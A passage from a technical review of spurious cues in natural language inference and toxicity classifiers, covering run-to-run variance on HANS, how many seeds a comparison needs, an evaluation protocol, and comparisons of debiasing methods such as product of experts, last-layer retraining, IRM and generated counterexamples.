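The size of HANS does not prevent this. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a model's accuracy between runs into two parts:

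Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × Σ_i Var(C_i) + (2/N²) × Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

Here N is the number of test examples, and C_i is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The first part measures how much the answers to individual examples vary, and the second measures how much they vary together. Over ten runs of BERT, the first part alone would have given HANS scores a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure was 1.51. On MNLI the figures were 0.18 and 0.24. The HANS pairs come from a few templates, so a model that gets one pair right tends to get many similar ones right. Generating more pairs from the same templates would hardly make the score more stable.

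Keeping the run with the best validation score doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the standard BERT model 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09% better than average on the test set.

### How many runs a three-point gain needs

Suppose that researchers train a baseline and a defence n times each, and that scores for both have a standard deviation of σ between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for n gives

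n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

For a gain of three points and σ = 1.5, this is 15.7 × 2.25 / 9 = 3.9, or four runs of each method. The table repeats the calculation for other standard deviations:

| Score | Source of σ | σ | Runs per method for a 3-point gain | Smallest gain that five runs can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset, BERT | Zhou and colleagues | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| HANS, BERT | Zhou and colleagues | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 points |
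| HANS, BERT with focal loss (γ = 5) | Rajič and colleagues | 3.2 | 18 | 5.7 points |
| HANS, BERT with a variant of product of experts | Ravuru and Srivastava | 4.4 | 34 | 7.8 points |
| HANS, non-entailments with lexical overlap, BERT | McCoy and colleagues | 12 | 252 | 21 points |

The formula treats σ as known. If σ is estimated from a few runs, each method needs at least one or two more runs than the formula gives, and never fewer than two in total. The figure of 4.4 is especially rough because it comes from only three runs.

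Experiments still commonly use three runs per method, which leaves the size of a gain uncertain. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, product of experts raised RoBERTa's score on HANS from 74.5% to 78.0% over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is about 0.5 to 6.5 points, so the defence probably helped, but the true benefit could be almost zero or nearly twice the reported one.

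### A protocol

The following procedure avoids these problems at a moderate cost:

1. Collect a few hundred counterexamples for validation, check their labels by hand and keep them out of training. Add as many examples that follow the cue, and choose settings by the accuracy of the worse half. With counterexamples alone, the best score could go to a model that has learned the cue in reverse, as debiased focal loss with γ = 2 does in the toy set.
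2. Try only a few widely spaced strengths, including zero. With 300 counterexamples and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so small differences between settings mean little. Decide in advance how much ordinary accuracy the defence may cost.
3. Set aside a second hard test for the same cue, from a different source, and use it once, after making every choice. A random part of the validation set is not enough, because examples from the same templates share the same quirks.
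4. Train the baseline and the defence for the same fixed number of passes, and give both the same number of attempts at tuning. Repeat the comparison with longer training. If the gain disappears, the baseline probably needed more training, or the effect of the defence has faded.
5. Run the final settings with new random seeds, using the formula above to decide how many. Report the average and standard deviation of all runs, including the bad ones.
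6. Report ordinary and hard accuracy for the same trained models, and split the hard score by label to reveal a model that merely predicts "entailment" less often.

Someone with only about 100 counterexamples may do better to train on them. Rajič and colleagues suggest that relevant examples could be more useful in the training set than for choosing γ, and adding 100 HANS examples improved BERT as much as their best focal loss setting did. If the counterexamples are used for training, the strength of the defence should be fixed beforehand, and the final test still needs examples from another source.

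## How much of the gain is left on harder tests

A defence can gain ten points on one hard test and nothing on another. Most studies report only one or two hard tests and use different baselines, so their results are difficult to combine. Ravuru and Srivastava compared seven defences more directly by training BERT and RoBERTa with each, using three random seeds, and testing the models on data of varying difficulty.

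### The same defences on several tests

Most of the defences used rules for the cues UNMASK had found, but Just Train Twice used none. In the product of experts, the bias-only model's only inputs were whether each rule was true or false. A weighted version also gave more weight to rare combinations of label and rule. Last-layer retraining used groups balanced using the rules, and another version retrained the whole network on the same groups. LEACE erases the directions in a model's internal representation that encode the cues. SCER, a method from 2026, regularises such directions and targets the error of the worst group. For natural language inference, SCER received only the negation cue.

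| Method | MNLI worst group, BERT | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.1% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product of experts | 73.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
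| Last layer retrained | 37.9% | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network retrained | 68.6% | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 35.2% | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 58.2% | 72.5% | | |

The weighted product of experts did best on HANS, gaining 12.6 points with BERT and 4.1 with RoBERTa. With only three runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 3 to 22 points for BERT and 1 to 7 for RoBERTa.

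BERT still misclassified most of the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Its accuracy on them rose from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 5% to 35% for constituents and from 1% to 19% for subsequences. The three runs of the unweighted version scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the lexical overlap pairs, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Judging by the overall scores, accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 99% to about 94%, although the paper reports it as above 97%.

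On SNLI, which shares many cues with MNLI, no defence gained more than half a point with either model. LEACE lost 18 points there with BERT.

ANLI, which online workers wrote to fool earlier models, was much harder. Product of experts scored below the 33.3% expected from guessing on all three rounds, with 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% using BERT and 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8% using RoBERTa. SCER with BERT came within 0.3 points of product of experts in every round, although the two had differed by four points on HANS.

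### Why the ranking reversed on CivilComments

Retraining only the last layer gained 13 to 16 points on CivilComments but sharply lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues in MNLI are patterns spread across three labels, which a new last layer cannot correct, whereas the cues in CivilComments all point to "toxic". This may not be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues list a gain of almost seven points on MNLI for last-layer retraining with hand-defined groups. The two MNLI results may differ because the balanced groups in the first came from training data that the network had already fitted.

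Much of the gain on CivilComments also seems unrelated to identity words. For comparison, the researchers formed groups from the ten single words most associated with a label, all of them insults. Retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 64.8%, and to 68.2% when they first filtered the candidate words statistically. Balancing toxic and harmless comments within any set of groups makes the model predict "toxic" more often, which raises worst-group accuracy because the worst group under standard training consists of toxic comments.

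The results for product of experts were similar. Correcting for insults gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the full set of rules, most of which concern identity. Compared with the simpler sets of cues, the full set made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Weakening the link between identity and toxicity should have this effect, but it lowers worst-group accuracy. Product of experts raised the lowest score by seven points but left the average over all 16 groups almost unchanged, at 77.6% compared with 77.7% for standard training.

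### Reversing a planted cue

Gains are much larger when researchers plant a cue themselves and reverse it in the test data. Grunenwald and colleagues did this with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019. IRM needs training data from at least two sources, or environments, in which the cue is not equally reliable. It minimises

Σ_e [ R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)² ]

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores. The derivative at w = 1 shows whether larger or smaller scores would reduce that loss. The constant λ sets how heavily the derivative counts.

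Suppose that 70% of the claims with "did not" are refuted in one source and 90% in another. Ordinary training on equal amounts of both gives "refuted" a probability of 0.8 for these claims, which is too high for the first source and too low for the second. The derivatives for the two sources are 0.14 and −0.14. Using the phrase lowers the sum of the two losses by 0.39 compared with guessing, but with λ = 100 it adds a penalty of 3.8, so ignoring the phrase gives a lower total. If the phrase were equally reliable in both sources, there would be no penalty, and a classifier trained with IRM would still use it.

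The team tested IRM on predicting the helpfulness of book reviews, the topics of news articles and the genres of films. For each task, they created a cue in three ways, such as inserting words that matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test data. IRM beat standard training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data with the same cue as the training set, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points.

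These gains look so large partly because a reversed cue pushes the baseline far below chance. In the case with the largest gain, standard training got 14.7% of film genres right and IRM got 72.8%. There were only two genres, so random guessing would also have beaten standard training by about 35 points. On HANS, by comparison, a model that always follows the cue scores 50%. The planted cues were also unusually easy to remove, because the researchers had built the environments to expose them. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that earlier work found little benefit from IRM on MNLI when the dataset's natural genres served as environments.

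They also tried two less artificial cues. The first was gender in short biographies, which the model had to sort into a typically male and a typically female profession. They selected biographies so that gender matched the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other, and none of the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was 44 points for the five most similar pairs and 27 for the five most different, probably because very different professions, such as rapper and nurse, are easier to tell apart without gender. Accuracy on attorneys and paralegals rose from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance. Gender cues occur naturally in biographies, but their strength in training and complete reversal in testing came from how the biographies were selected.

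For the second test, they added actors' names to film reviews at a frequency of 5%, mostly Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones:

| Test review | Standard training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM gained ten points on reviews with a misleading name and lost four on ordinary reviews. With a weaker penalty (λ = 10), it scored slightly better than standard training on all test reviews combined but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity to misleading names.

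All these experiments trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compared IRM only with standard training. They do not show how IRM compares with reweighting or resampling, or whether it works when the whole network is trained.

### Other cues remain

Gains may shrink because a correction removes some cues and the model then relies on others. If so, correcting many cues together should help on more kinds of tests.

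Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried this with single words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. They measured each cue's association with a label by

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of examples with the cue, p is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is one third. For a phrase that appears in 100 examples, 83 of them contradictions, z is 10.5. If it appeared in 10,000 examples with the same share, z would be 105, so the measure puts common cues first. Their filter builds a dataset in batches. It recalculates z for every cue after each batch and rejects new examples whose cues already point too strongly to their label.

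BERT trained on the resulting data gained up to 2.8 points on tests for hypothesis cues, up to 13.3 on HANS and up to 4.2 on average over a broad suite of adversarial tests. Correcting many cues helped on several kinds of test, but the largest gain on the suite was about a third of the largest gain on HANS, which suggests that remaining cues are not the only problem.

Some cues are also hard to list, because a topic can come up in many different words. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a sentiment classifier built on Llama 2 treated any mention of food as positive. A rule that looks for the word "food" would miss a complaint about soggy breading. *CURE* used GPT-4o to label the main concept of each review, trained models on reviews whose concepts predicted the sentiment best, and tested them on reviews whose concepts predicted it least.

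Their method adds a small network that changes each text's representation until a second classifier can no longer identify the concept. A third network reconstructs the original representation from the changed one, which helps preserve other information. The F1 score rose by about ten points on film reviews and two on business reviews. Again, the researchers had selected the training data to make the cue strong.

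### Too few counterexamples

Removing a cue does not teach a model what to use instead, so relying less on known cues does not always lead to better answers. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much BERT's predictions changed when they edited the cues out of a text. Retraining the last layer reduced this effect by 62%, but worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell from 62% to 38%. Retraining the whole network also reduced the effect by 62%, yet it gained much less on HANS than product of experts, which reduced the effect by only 52%.

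How many counterexamples a model needs depends on what it learned in pretraining. RoBERTa and BERT were trained on the same MNLI examples with no defence, and RoBERTa got 81% of the lexical overlap pairs in HANS right when the hypothesis did not follow, compared with 10% for BERT. More pretraining raised accuracy on these pairs by more than any of the defences did for BERT.

If counterexamples are too scarce, generating more of them should help. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on an inference dataset to write new premises and hypotheses for a given label. At first, it copied the dataset's cues so faithfully that the filter rejected about 85% of the pairs based on SNLI. They therefore trained it further on examples that passed the filter, while penalising the words that had caused others to fail. A RoBERTa classifier then removed pairs whose label looked doubtful. The table shows the results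 for BERT on SNLI:

| Training data | Number of pairs | SNLI test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original and filtered new pairs | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered original and filtered new pairs | 927,906 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Adding new pairs raised accuracy on the hard subset by 1.4 points without lowering it on the ordinary test. Filtering the original pairs as well added another point on the hard subset but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 2.6 points. Product of experts and debiased focal loss, which need no new text, had reached 82.2% and 83.0% on the hard subset with smaller losses on the ordinary test. Generating the data took about 59 hours per dataset on one A100 graphics processor, and most of that time was spent writing the pairs.

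These results do not support scarcity as the main obstacle on SNLI, but they are a weak test of it because a generator trained on SNLI mostly recombines what SNLI already contains. Rajič and colleagues added 1,000 HANS-style examples to MNLI, with sentence patterns that MNLI lacks, and raised BERT's HANS score to 94%. The generated data and the changed loss also seem to address partly different problems, since using the generated data with product of experts further raised accuracy on the hard subsets of both SNLI and MNLI.

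### The test matches the corrected cue

A defence has an advantage on any test built around a cue it was given. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat their worst-group results on MNLI as secondary, because the groups depend on negation and so do several of their rules. Three of their ten rules also measure the words that premise and hypothesis share, which is the cue HANS targets, so the same problem applies to HANS, although they consider it free of the problem.

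The cues a method receives can affect how much it gains on harder tests. SCER received only the negation cue, and with BERT it scored highest of all the methods on the negation groups. On HANS it gained 7.2 points, while the weighted product of experts, which also received the overlap rules, gained 12.6. With RoBERTa, their HANS gains were 0.8 and 4.1 points, respectively.

The match cannot explain every gain on HANS, since SCER gained there without any information about overlap. Product of experts also gained when its only cues were single words, which carry no information about overlap. With those cues, BERT scored 60.5% on HANS, eight points above standard training and about three below its score with the full set of rules. The single-word result comes from only one seed, and it conflicts with experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, in which correcting for hypothesis wording did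 not help on HANS. Some corrections may make the model less confident in general, as focal loss does, which would change some answers on HANS whatever the cue.

### A stronger model has less to gain

RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS, so it could gain at most 25.5 points, while BERT could gain 47.6. The weighted product of experts achieved 26% of the possible gain for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa. At the same share as BERT, RoBERTa would have gained 6.7 points instead of 4.1, so having less room to improve explains much of the difference between the two models' gains, but not all. RoBERTa still had plenty of room to improve on subsequence pairs where the hypothesis did not follow, since it got 60% of them wrong.

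On CivilComments, RoBERTa, the stronger model, had a worst-group accuracy of 55.7% with standard training, three points below BERT's. Retraining the last layer added 16.5 points for RoBERTa and 12.9 for BERT. Better pretraining can teach a model that word order changes meaning, but it may not weaken an association between identity words and abuse, which is also common in pretraining text.

### The task is hard for other reasons

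ANLI fits this explanation best. Most of its examples require outside facts or several steps of reasoning, which no reweighting of MNLI would supply.

But difficulty alone would lead to scores near 33%, not below it. Scores below chance mean that the new models still share many mistakes with the ones the workers attacked. The results by round support this, since RoBERTa beat BERT by nine points in the first round, where the workers had attacked a BERT model, but lost its lead in the other two, where they had attacked RoBERTa models. ANLI therefore partly measures how similar a model is to a particular older model, which has little to do with whether a defence removed a cue.

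Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their inference models on other tasks without further training. To classify a text, the models estimated the probability that it entailed each possible label. On film review sentiment, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 1.5. On news topics, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.8 points and BERT's by 5.8, though BERT's scores varied by more than that between runs. The gain on HANS was not a sign of broadly better language understanding.

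### Cues in large language models

Larger models also learn cues during fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and pairs of similar questions. Every combination of model and dataset had a gap in accuracy between examples that follow a cue and counterexamples.

In one of their experiments, every negative film review in the training set began with a marker. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model classified 88% of a balanced test set correctly, whether or not the marker was present. After fine-tuning, it classified 51% correctly and relied mostly on the marker. The model could already classify sentiment, but this did not stop it from learning to rely on a cue that made the training task trivial.

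They also propose a correction that needs no new training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components, and keep only the largest 5% to 20% of them. This reduced the gap by 23% to 68% across the 12 combinations and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract describes the best case as a fivefold reduction, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. They chose how many components to keep based on results on the evaluation data, so the reductions are probably somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that part of the effect may simply come from moving the model back towards its original state.

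Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common memory-saving method that trains only a small number of added parameters, did not prevent the problem on CivilComments. When LoRA had enough parameters to match the accuracy of full fine-tuning, the gap was similar or larger.

Using a language model as a generative classifier does not protect against dataset bias either. This kind of classifier learns what texts with each label look like and chooses the label that makes a given text most probable. *Generative vs Discriminative* tested this with BERT and GPT-2 on film reviews and CivilComments. When cues were easy to find, generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but much lower worst-group accuracy.

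Models can also rely on cues without any training on the task. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) chose 16 diseases for which they considered the patient's gender irrelevant, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed any of them. Changing a single gender word altered 9.7% to 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. The model was never trained on these summaries, so there are no training examples to reweight or resample.

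Instructions did not solve the problem. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings caused 126 more errors than it corrected. Asking it to reason step by step fixed 36% of the errors but made 48% of the correct answers wrong. The paper's own method compares the model's top answer in an early layer with its top answer in the last layer. If the two match, the method strengthens that answer when the model's preference for it has grown between the layers, and usually weakens it otherwise. If they differ, it leaves the answer unchanged. This fixed 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the disease with the most inconsistent answers, changing a gender word still altered 38.0% of answers, down from 53.5%.
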